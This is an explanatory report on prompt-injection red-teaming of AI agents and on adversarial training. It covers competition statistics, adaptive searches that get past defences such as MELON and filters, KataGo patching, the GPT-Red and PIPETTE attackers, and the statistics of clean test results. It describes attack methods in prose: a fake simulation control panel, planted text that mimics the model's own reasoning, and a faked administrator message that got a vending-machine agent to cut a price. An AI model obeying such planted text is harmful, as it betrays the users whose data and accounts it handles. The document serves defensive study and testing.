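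This requirement makes the published rates lower than the rates at which agents did something harmful. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final reply also met the judges' criteria in about 53% of those cases, which gives the published rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the reply met the criteria in only 24% of such cases, so its success rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. Some of the harmful actions that weren't counted as successful attacks would still matter, because a user who learns from the agent's reply that it has sent a password to a stranger can change the password but can't undo the disclosure.

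The number of successful attacks against each model grew roughly linearly with the number of attempts, so participants weren't running out of attacks that worked. They may not have been finding new weaknesses, however, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates. A participant could find one effective attack, change a few words and score again. For several models, the count began to rise faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because somebody had found a good template.

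One particularly successful template told the agent that its whole situation was a simulation and supplied a fake control panel for it. A single participant wrote 63 nearly identical versions, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

### Do attacks carry over to other models?

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had beaten strong models usually worked on weaker ones, but attacks that had beaten weaker models rarely worked on strong ones. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

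Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on the strongest models exploit deeper weaknesses in how language models follow instructions. That may be true, but at least part of the transfer between models has a simpler explanation. The 44 attacks come from only 13 scenarios, and a scenario in which the strongest model fails is probably easy to attack on any model. Participants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another, which would make attacks look more transferable than they are.

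The reruns also show that an attack's success depends partly on luck. Many attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model they had beaten, though at least half of the attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again. Since the competition ran each attack only once, presumably some recorded failures would have succeeded on another try and some recorded successes would have failed.

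One-way transfer can make it worthwhile for an attacker to practise on the hardest target available. Someone who can't test an attack on a company's private agent can develop it on a strong public model and expect a fair chance of success elsewhere.

### How the competition differed from real attacks

The organisers gave participants more information than most real attackers have, and they also asked developers to switch off any filters that normally screen the text going into or out of the model. Those filters can make a large difference. In Anthropic's own browser tests, an automated attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 8.0% of attempts when the model had no other protection, 7.6% with Anthropic's older safeguards, and 1.4% with its newer ones.

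Most of the models also ran with "thinking" turned off, so they answered without first writing out their reasoning. In the reruns, attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 30% of the time with thinking and 35% without it. If other models behave the same way, the competition made them look slightly more vulnerable to attack than they would be in use.

Other differences made the participants' task harder than a real attacker's. They had to hide the attack from the user, but someone who only wants to delete files may not care whether the user finds out. They also had only a single turn, while a real attacker might send a harmless message first, wait for the agent's reply and build on it.

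### What does 0.5% per attempt mean over 200 attempts?

An attacker whose email fails can usually send another. If attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 are independent, a 0.5% chance of success per attempt gives about a 63% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰).

The calculation assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed. Suppose instead that the agent fails half the time in one situation out of 100 and never fails in the other 99. Its average failure rate is still 0.5%, but an attacker who picks a situation at random and tries it 200 times has only about a 1% chance of success, because that is the chance of picking the one situation where the agent can fail. At this average failure rate, 63% is the highest possible chance of success for 200 attempts at one randomly chosen situation, and any variation in the failure rate between situations lowers it.

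Opus 4.5's competition results varied a lot between scenarios. It faced about 12,000 attempts, or around 320 per scenario. If every attempt had had a 0.5% chance of success, participants should have beaten it in about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but they did so in 13. Uneven effort could explain some of the gap, because participants chose which scenarios to attack.

A rough alternative is to treat those 13 scenarios as vulnerable and the other 24 as safe. If participants spread their attempts evenly, the success rate in the 13 was about 1.4%. An attacker who tried 200 times in a scenario chosen at random would then have a 33% chance of success. One who knew to choose a vulnerable scenario would have a 94% chance. Neither figure is 63%, although both come from the same average of 0.5%. (The 24 scenarios are unlikely to be completely safe, so the 33% is probably too low.)

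Several tests have measured the effect of repetition directly. CAISI tried each attack 25 times on an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, and Schneier on Security gives some from a newer one. The last column shows what the success rate would have been if attempts were independent and equally promising:

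| Test and target | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 80% in 25 | nearly 100% |
| Nakash and colleagues, GPT-4o (airline) | 70% | 85% in 4 | 99% |
| Gray Swan, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Gray Swan, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| Gray Swan, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7% |
| Gray Swan, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 38% |

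Repetition helps the attacker, but by less than the formula predicts. In CAISI's test, a fifth of the attacks failed all 25 times. If each try had a 57% chance of succeeding, the odds of 25 failures in a row would have been less than one in a billion.

Part of the reason is that the harmful tasks differed so much. CAISI's ranged from sending a harmless email to an elaborate theft that required the agent to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and the sent message, and then demand a ransom. The theft seldom worked, but attackers could often get the agent to download and run a malicious program, which might do just as much damage. CAISI therefore recommends reporting results for each task as well as the average.

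Real attackers can also do better than the formula predicts. They can choose the easiest situation, and they can learn from their failures, as the automated attacker in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform* did.

A user who receives 200 hostile emails from unrelated senders, each trying a different attack, faces a risk closer to 63% that at least one succeeds. If all 200 are copies of one template, they tend to succeed or fail together.

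### Why fixed lists of attacks mislead

The easiest way to test an agent is to run a list of known attacks. The list goes out of date quickly because developers can train against it, and the attacks' success rate then falls even if the underlying weakness remains.

CAISI measured how much tests with known attacks can understate an agent's vulnerability. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. On tasks in a simulated workplace, the strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the workplace tasks and testing them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging environments that the team had not designed them for.

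Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did the same to 12 published defences. Their attacks are adaptive, which means that the attacker revises them in response to the target and its defences. All of them follow the same loop:

1. Propose some candidate attacks.
2. Score each one by trying it on the defended target.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Update the method of writing candidates, using what the scores and responses revealed, and start again.

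Either people or programs can run this loop. In the researchers' search version, a language model writes new candidates after reading a sample of earlier ones with their results. A second language model scores each attempt from 1 to 10. Every candidate may fail at the start, so the program needs the scores to tell which one came closest. It keeps a varied set of good candidates so that it doesn't get stuck refining a single idea. Another version also updates the attacking model's weights through reinforcement learning.

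The defences fall into four groups. Some add wording or markers to the prompt to remind the model which text to obey. Some train the model on examples of attacks. Others use a separate filter to detect malicious text, and the rest rely on a secret that the attacker supposedly doesn't know.

MELON, which belongs to the last group, runs the agent twice. The second time, it replaces the user's request with an unrelated request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call can't have come from the user's request, so it probably came from planted text. The search got past this check by finding instructions that took effect only when the agent was working on the user's real task. Against one model, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without information about MELON, and in 95% when the attacking model had a description of how the defence works.

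These results show the share of 80 scenarios in which the attack worked, for seven of the defences on two models. The fixed attack is the benchmark's standard template, and the adaptive attack is the search, with up to 800 queries per scenario.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
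| Spotlighting (prompt) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (secret) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

(For Protect AI, the researchers left out some scenarios in which the attack could not have worked.)

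The fixed attack template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A developer who tested only with that template would have concluded that the model was safe, and could have credited any defence with a perfect score.

Nasr and colleagues got similar results with the other defences. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, failed in 5% of scenarios under the fixed attack and 96% under the search. Circuit Breakers and RPO, which protect mainly against jailbreaks, failed 100% and 98% of the time against the reinforcement learning attack. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. The papers that introduced these defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

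The defences Spotlighting and PIGuard cut the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to just under 50%. But the search ran only once per scenario and its results vary a lot between runs, so Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would close much of the gap. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

A real attacker would usually not get 800 tries at somebody else's agent, with feedback on each, but the search often needed far fewer. The median number of queries before its first success was 14 for Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting, and 110 in the slowest case, GPT-5 Mini with MELON. An attacker could also run the search on a private copy of the same model and defence, then use only the finished attack on the victim. Automated attacks are also getting cheaper. Zhou and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to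 revise attacks after reading what the agent did, and it outperformed an attacker based on DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion.

People are still better at this than the search. Nasr and colleagues held their own competition, with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison gives people an advantage, because there were often hundreds of them and the search had one run. But the best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%. Most attempts failed, even in scenarios that somebody beat. In one challenge with GPT-5 Mini and Prompt Sandwiching, only 0.2% of submissions worked.

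For similar reasons, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends competitions for testing models that already resist known attacks.

Nasr and colleagues did not test one important type of defence, in which the agent chooses all its tool calls before it reads any untrusted text. Planted instructions then arrive too late to add a new action, so the attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the scenarios. But such an agent can't do tasks where the next step depends on what it reads, such as carrying out the requests in an email. Their results are therefore strong evidence against defences that leave the model to decide which text to obey, but not against restricting what the agent can do.

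### Results since the competition

Dziemian and colleagues planned to repeat the competition regularly with new scenarios and models. Newer models have done better on Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect prompt injection. In July 2026, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, had a rate of 16.5%. Anthropic has reported that a later model, Mythos 5.1, is its most robust yet on the benchmark. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios.

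Progress was uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts, barely better than the 20.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The ranking of models also depends on the test. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Sol was the most robust of the three GPT-5.6 models, ahead of Terra (30.4%) and Luna (43.9%). The ranking was reversed in OpenAI's own tests of indirect attacks, where Luna had the lowest average attack success rate (2.94%), followed by Terra (3.32%) and Sol (3.77%).

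Some of the improvement may come from the competition itself. Gray Swan gave the participating developers the successful attacks on their own models and on open-weight models to help them make later models more robust.

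## Does training against discovered attacks remove the weakness?

Developers who find a working attack usually want to train the agent to resist it. In adversarial training, they include the attack in the agent's training and reward the agent for coping with it. The attack then normally stops working, but the agent may have learned only to recognise that attack, and may still make the same kind of mistake when the next one looks slightly different.

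### Why the next attack can still work

Let L(θ, α) be the target's average loss when its weights are θ and the adversary follows strategy α. In Go, the loss could be 1 for a lost game and 0 for a win. Ideally, adversarial training would find the weights that do best against the worst possible adversary:

min over θ of max over α in A of L(θ, α)

Here A contains every strategy that the threat model allows. Nobody can search all of A in a game like Go, so the developer finds n attacks and solves an easier problem:

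min over θ of max over i = 1, …, n of L(θ, αᵢ)

The worst of the n attacks can't do more damage than the worst attack in A, but it may do much less. Even if the target's loss is zero on all n, its worst-case loss over A could be anything from 0 to 1. A real adversary also chooses its attack after the developer has frozen the weights, so it can look for one that isn't among the n.

Training against one attack can increase an agent's worst-case loss. The rock-paper-scissors agent that chose rock half the time lost an average of 0.25 per round to an opponent that always played paper. Training it against that opponent teaches it to always play scissors. It then loses every round to an opponent that always plays rock, so its exploitability has risen from 0.25 to 1. If the developer next trains it only against rock, it learns to always play paper, which always loses to scissors, and the cycle continues.

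A target that trains against all three opponents at once learns to play each move a third of the time, which nobody can exploit. Three attacks are enough because every strategy in this game is a mixture of three moves. Nobody has a complete list of attacks for Go or for emails, so the developer has to hope that what the target learns from some attacks will protect it from others.

### Patching KataGo

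In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences against the cyclic attack, in which the adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captures the ring. They expected Go to be one of the easier settings for achieving robustness, because KataGo plays far better than people, the adversary can only make legal moves, and learning to beat adversaries shouldn't require playing worse against anyone else. People can also easily stop the attack by capturing the small group inside the ring before losing the ring.

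The first defence, which KataGo's developer had already applied, added cyclic positions to the training. At first, 0.08% of self-play games started from these hand-written positions, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found other versions of the attack. The original adversary's win rate fell to 0%. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further against the defended network, it won 92% of games with a slight variant of its old strategy. The extra training took 8% of the compute used for the defence.

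They also trained an adversary from an early checkpoint that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, hoping it would find a different one. It found what they call the gift attack. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently so that it can capture one in return. But the adversary has arranged the stones so that this recapture would recreate an earlier board position, which Go's superko rule forbids. KataGo can't recapture, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

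The mistake is odd because KataGo's network receives a list of the moves that superko forbids. The exchange wouldn't have benefited KataGo even without the rule. A person would avoid the trap by not offering the stones. The gift adversary won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits of search per move. Tseng and colleagues consider KataGo superhuman from about 64 visits.

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the new adversaries to the training data. By May, the gift adversary's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% in 200 games, and the latest cyclic adversary's had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which builds a larger, more oblong ring. It won 75% of games against the May network at 4,096 visits.

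This last adversary also beat older KataGo networks. At 65,536 visits, it won 35% of games against the December 2023 network, more than the 27% won by an adversary trained for that network. So the new weakness probably existed before the latest patch, but earlier searches for attacks had found other ways to win.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second defence alternated between training the defender and training the attacker. Tseng and colleagues started with the undefended KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo on a mixture of 18% games against the latest adversary and 82% self-play, which was meant to preserve its general strength. Then they froze KataGo and trained the adversary to beat it.

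Each defended network quickly learned to beat the adversary it was training against, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. Its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though the adversary's strategy was very weak. The final network also beat all the earlier adversaries.

The researchers then trained a new adversary, again starting from the early checkpoint, which had never played against the intermediate networks. Its training used less than 5% of the compute used to train the final network, and it won 81% of games at 512 visits. It had learned another cyclic attack, this time leaving many of its own stones open to immediate capture. KataGo could have escaped by capturing one of them, but it made an unnecessary connecting move instead and lost the ring.

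To a person, the cyclic attacks from the nine rounds look nearly the same. They differ mainly in the size and position of the ring and of the group inside it, and someone who could stop one could almost certainly stop them all. KataGo had to learn to handle each variation separately. It had apparently not learned the general fact about rings that would have let it handle them all.

The defences did help when KataGo searched more. These are the adversaries' win rates at different numbers of visits, where Tseng and colleagues give them:

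| Defended network | Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | | |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | | 59% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh adversary | 81% | 4% | |
| After nine rounds | Second fresh adversary | 91% | 5% | |

The original adversary had won 97% of games against the undefended network at 4,096 visits, so 59% is an improvement. The research team's web page *Iterated adversarial training* describes the final network as "easily attacked until it uses high amounts of search". The fresh adversary's 4% win rate at high search is encouraging, but it doesn't show that no attack works there. The ninth-round adversary won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, although it had never trained against more than 512 visits.

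A stalled adversary may also improve suddenly. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor) before it found a strategy that worked against an opponent using a lot of search.

Any Go program plays better when it searches more, so some of the benefit of search does not come from the defences. To allow for this, Tseng and colleagues also played each network against a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. The networks needed a larger increase in search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat their own copies, which is a poor result because those adversaries lose to amateurs.

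The nine rounds also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. With both networks using 4,096 visits, the final network lost 66% of its games to the undefended network it started from.

Training a Go program to resist known attacks took far less compute than finding those attacks. All nine rounds of defence took 282 GPU-days, while training the nine adversaries took 5,114, or 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that a Go program might become fully robust if someone could produce a large and varied enough supply of attacks with less compute.

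### Is self-play to blame?

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, because KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn to judge groups of stones by a local rule that fails on large rings.

Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch by self-play, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original cyclic adversary, which can't beat amateurs, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits without further training. After further training, the adversary won 78% of games against the transformer at 65,536 visits. The transformer misjudged rings even on boards as small as 11 by 11.

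The convolutional design is not the sole cause, and the researchers suspect self-play. A program may have little reason to explore strange positions if its opponent always has the same strength and style of play. Two copies could share a wrong rule for judging rings, and neither would exploit the other's mistake.

That seems plausible, but it is an argument by elimination. Tseng and colleagues didn't train a strong Go program another way to see whether it resisted the attack, and they say deep learning in general could be at fault. They also don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. Their nine-round defence included games against an adversary, but 82% of its games were self-play. They suggest trying methods that train against a whole population of strategies, or that aim directly for an equilibrium, as some successful poker and Stratego programs do.

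### How GPT-Red learns to attack

OpenAI has tried to generate many more attacks on language-model agents. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to write prompt injections and, to a lesser extent, jailbreaks. The researchers started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much compute as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its recent production models. This is the largest published training run devoted to safety.

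GPT-Red also learns by self-play, but its two sides have different jobs. In the main version, each round goes like this:

1. The training program picks a task, such as summarising some documents, and one of several defender models to carry it out.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, and a harmful goal, such as sending a password to a stranger.
3. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, reads what happened and revises it as often as its budget allows.
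4. Automatic checks decide whether the final attack is valid.
5. The defender resumes its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender carries out the harmful goal, and the defender earns one if it resists and finishes the user's task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The validity checks matter because an attacker that learns from rewards will use invalid attacks if they are rewarded. It might change the format of a search tool's output, even though a real attacker could only change the contents of one web page. GPT-Red is allowed to edit a single tool response or a few unprotected files, and it gets no reward for an attack that breaks the rules. For jailbreaks, another check rejects requests that already contain the forbidden information and only ask the model to translate or rephrase it.

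The researchers use many defenders because, in their early experiments, an attacker with a single opponent often settled on a narrow class of attacks and kept repeating it. This behavior, called mode collapse, makes the attacker much less useful as a source of training data. A varied group of defenders, each resistant to different attacks, encourages the attacker to learn what works on the defender it is facing. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, attacks it had written for one often failed on the others.

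As training went on, GPT-Red moved from crude commands to more elaborate methods. In one of these, the planted text imitates the target's own private reasoning, and the target continues as though it had produced the harmful step itself. Later versions of the attacker also beat nearly all the earlier defenders more often than previous versions had. Similarly, each Go adversary beat the networks from earlier rounds.

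### Does GPT-Red beat human red-teamers?

To compare GPT-Red with people, the researchers tested it on scenarios from Gray Swan's prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for humans.

The 13% is probably the average success rate of human attacks, not the share of scenarios that at least one person beat. Wallace and colleagues describe their comparison in terms of average attack success, and participants in the competition had together beaten even the most robust model in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human figure when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and did much better once it could try attacks on the target, so part of GPT-Red's lead comes from being able to test its attacks. Nasr and colleagues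 had found that people did better than an automated search, but only when everyone's successes were pooled.

Wallace and colleagues warn that their result doesn't show that GPT-Red is generally better than people, who may think of scenarios or types of attack that it misses. But it can attack real systems. After practising on a simulation, it persuaded an AI agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. It did this by faking evidence that its message came from a trusted administrator.

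### GPT-5.6 against its own sparring partner

OpenAI had used earlier versions of GPT-Red in training several previous models. For GPT-5.6, it used the finished attacker to generate prompt injections and rewarded the model for resisting them. The results depend a lot on who wrote the attacks and whether the attacker could adjust them to GPT-5.6:

| Test | Source of the attacks | Adjusted to GPT-5.6? | Result for GPT-5.6 |
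|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | GPT-Red | Yes | Failed on 0.05% of attempts |
| Competition scenarios | GPT-Red | Yes | Failed on under 4% of attempts |
| Strong attacks kept out of training | GPT-Red | No | Resisted more than half; best result across held-out sets 89% |
| Attacks that imitate the model's reasoning | A related OpenAI attacker | No | Resisted 95.9% (GPT-5.1: 5.2%) |
| Attacks saved from the competition | People | No | Resisted all |

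For the third row, the researchers ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out some datasets and all agentic coding tasks. Across these tests, robustness ranged from just over 50% to 89%. At the low end, nearly half the attacks could still be working, although scoring errors kept any model from reaching 100%. Resisting stronger attacks after training only on weaker ones is good evidence that the model learned more than a list of specific attacks, but the same attacker wrote both halves.

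The test with the under-4% result has a similar limit. Its scenarios were new to GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red could revise its attacks after seeing how the model responded. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's earlier attacks and may have learned the patterns in them. Only the human attacks came from an independent source, and those were fixed texts written for older models. (GPT-5.6 also improved on TensorTrust, an older collection of attacks by players of an online game.) None of these tests used an attacker that was both independent and able to adapt.

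GPT-5.6 Sol was much better than GPT-5.5 at resisting GPT-Red's attacks, but barely better on Gray Swan's benchmark, which uses somebody else's attacks. This doesn't mean the whole approach is useless, since GPT-5.5 had also trained against earlier versions of GPT-Red.

The Go results suggest also testing a finished model by training the adversary further against it. KataGo looked safe after each round until Tseng and colleagues did this. GPT-Red could revise its attacks on GPT-5.6, but its weights came from training against older models. Wallace and colleagues report no test in which they trained GPT-Red further against the finished GPT-5.6. The final KataGo network would also have looked like a success if it had been judged only by the adversaries it had trained against.

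### When the attacker keeps repeating itself

An automated attacker may supply thousands of examples that all rely on the same trick. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in two earlier attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Both are language models trained with reinforcement learning to write prompt injections.

The researchers ran each attacker against two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 560 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. They then trained the models on the successful attacks in two ways. In supervised training, the model copied recordings of correct behaviour. In reinforcement learning, it earned a reward for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker.

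Finally, they tested the models on 40 combinations from another benchmark, with three attack methods not used in training. One used fixed texts, and the other two could revise an attack about 250 times.

Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the training combinations and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. But PISmith's attacks did not make better training data. The table shows how often each trained model failed under the worst of the three test attacks. The last column is for a new attacker that He and colleagues designed to produce more varied attacks.

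| Target and type of training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

He and colleagues emphasise that the more successful attacker produced the less robust model in three of the four cases. But there were only 40 test combinations, and two of the three differences are of just one or two combinations. Only the first row shows a large gap, 11 failures against 19. The safer conclusion is that PISmith's extra successes brought no clear benefit. In the first row they may have brought none at all, because one of the three test attacks beat the untrained Qwen3-4B on 46% of a larger set.

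Supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks lowered failure rates, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama-3.1-8B completed from 40% to 15%, and an agent that does less is harder to misuse. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 became more robust without losing general ability.

### Rewarding new strategies

RL-Hammer and PISmith both encourage an attacker to vary the wording of its attacks. The attacker can do this by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant sentences while using the same trick each time. He et al. wanted to measure variety in the tricks themselves.

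They had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. An algorithm then reduced the descriptions to a short list of basic strategies, so that a few of them in combination could account for each attack. For any new attack, another language model judged how completely the listed strategies explained it, on a scale that the researchers converted to run from 0 to 1. Their new attacker, PIPETTE-Red, earns an additional reward of

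r = S · (1 − E)

where S is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed, and E is the explanation score. A successful attack that uses a familiar strategy might score E = 0.9 and earn 0.1. A successful attack that uses a new one might score 0.1 and earn 0.9. Nonsense that fools nobody earns nothing, however original it is. The researchers rebuild the list during training, so a new strategy stops paying once it has become familiar.

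They used the same score to look for mode collapse. If an attacker keeps discovering useful strategies, its growing list should get better at explaining attacks from other sources. RL-Hammer's score on an unseen set of attacks levelled off at about 0.20 for Qwen3-4B and 0.35 for Llama-3.1-8B, and PISmith's stopped improving early. PIPETTE-Red's score reached about 0.60 and 0.77 for the same models. Nobody has checked the language model's judgements against human judgements, so the failure rates in the table are stronger evidence.

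The complete PIPETTE method also changes how the target learns. The model first learns to check whether each tool result contains instructions and whether its next action serves the user's request. During training, it gets feedback on individual words as well as on the final result. Under the stronger of the two searches, the failure rate fell from 92.5% to 10% for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and from 70% to 5% for Qwen3.6-27B. Both models still completed almost as many ordinary tasks as before.

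These are good results against attacks the models had not trained on. But the attacking model had only 4 billion parameters, and He and colleagues ran a single round of attack and defence. They did not retrain PIPETTE-Red against the hardened models, so their defence is also untested against a retrained attacker, which is the test KataGo failed.

### Do scale and diversity explain the difference?

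GPT-Red had far more compute and a much wider range of tasks than RL-Hammer or PISmith, and it faced a varied group of opponents. One plausible conclusion is that adversarial training works once the attacks are numerous and varied enough.

The evidence that variety helps is fairly good. In He and colleagues' experiment, PISmith supplied 67% more attacks than RL-Hammer for Qwen3-4B, with no clear benefit. PIPETTE-Red supplied only 16% more than PISmith, yet failures after ordinary reinforcement learning fell from 19 to 8 out of 40. The number of attacks can't easily explain that drop. Wallace and colleagues' trouble with a single defender also suggests that variety helps, though they describe those early experiments only briefly.

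There is less evidence about scale. In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues found that a defender became more robust when its attacker learned alongside it than when the attacker stayed frozen. That favours attackers that keep learning, but it doesn't separate the effect of more training from the effect of the more varied attacks that come with it. GPT-5.6 is also much more capable than a model with 4 or 8 billion parameters, and may learn more general lessons from the same examples. It would be risky to rely on this, since KataGo was already superhuman and still learned about rings one variation at a time.

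Part of the difference may also come from the tests. He and colleagues tested their models with attack methods that weren't used in training, while OpenAI's adaptive tests of GPT-5.6 used the same attacker as its training. Nobody has put RL-Hammer's or PISmith's defenders and GPT-5.6 through the same test, so the size of the real difference is unclear.

OpenAI is still working on the problem. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated searching for jailbreaks that work across many requests, and OpenAI plans to continue automated red-teaming while the model is in use. For the later GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports new training techniques and further rounds with its latest internal attackers, and says the model resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

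A more informative measure of progress would be the compute needed to train an adversary that beats the finished target at a given rate, as Tseng and colleagues propose for Go. If each round of defensive training doubled the compute needed, the defence would be improving even if every version eventually lost. Their new adversary needed about 500 GPU-days to win 60% of games against the final KataGo network at 256 visits, less than the original adversary had needed against the undefended network.

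## What does it prove when a red team finds nothing?

After KataGo's developer patched it, the network lost none of 200 test games to the gift adversary, but it lost 75% of its games to the next adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained. The 200 games were good evidence that the patched network could beat the gift adversary, but almost no evidence that it could beat others.

A clean result means that the testers found no failure. Its value depends on how many trials they ran, how they chose those trials, and whether they would have found a failure if one existed.

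### The rule of three

If an agent fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

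This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication. A surgeon who has done 100 operations of one kind without a death can rule out only death rates above about 3%.

After 3,000 clean trials, the upper limit on an agent's failure rate is 0.1%. If people use the agent a million times a day, that limit allows 1,000 failures a day. An agent that fails once in 10,000 uses would cause about 100 failures a day, and it would pass the 3,000-trial test 74% of the time. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, testers would need 3 million clean trials.

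The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below the limit.

The upper limit is not a best guess at the failure rate either, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using it as one to be conservative can lead to bad decisions later. For example, suppose a new agent passed all 300 of its trials and an old one failed 60 times in 30,000. The new agent's upper limit is 1% and the old one's measured rate is 0.2%, so a company that treats the limit as an estimate will keep the old agent, even if all its other evidence suggests the new one is better.

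### What the rule assumes

The rule of three holds only if the agent stays the same, the judge detects every failure, the trials are independent, and testers draw them from the conditions of ordinary use.

A judge that misses half of all failures doubles the upper limit, because 3,000 trials then provide only as much evidence as 1,500 with a perfect judge. Trials that resemble each other also count for less. Testers often write a few templates and produce many variants of each, and an agent that copes with one variant will probably cope with the next. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of trials by

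1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With 25 variants and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 3,000 trials then count as about 880 independent trials, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%.

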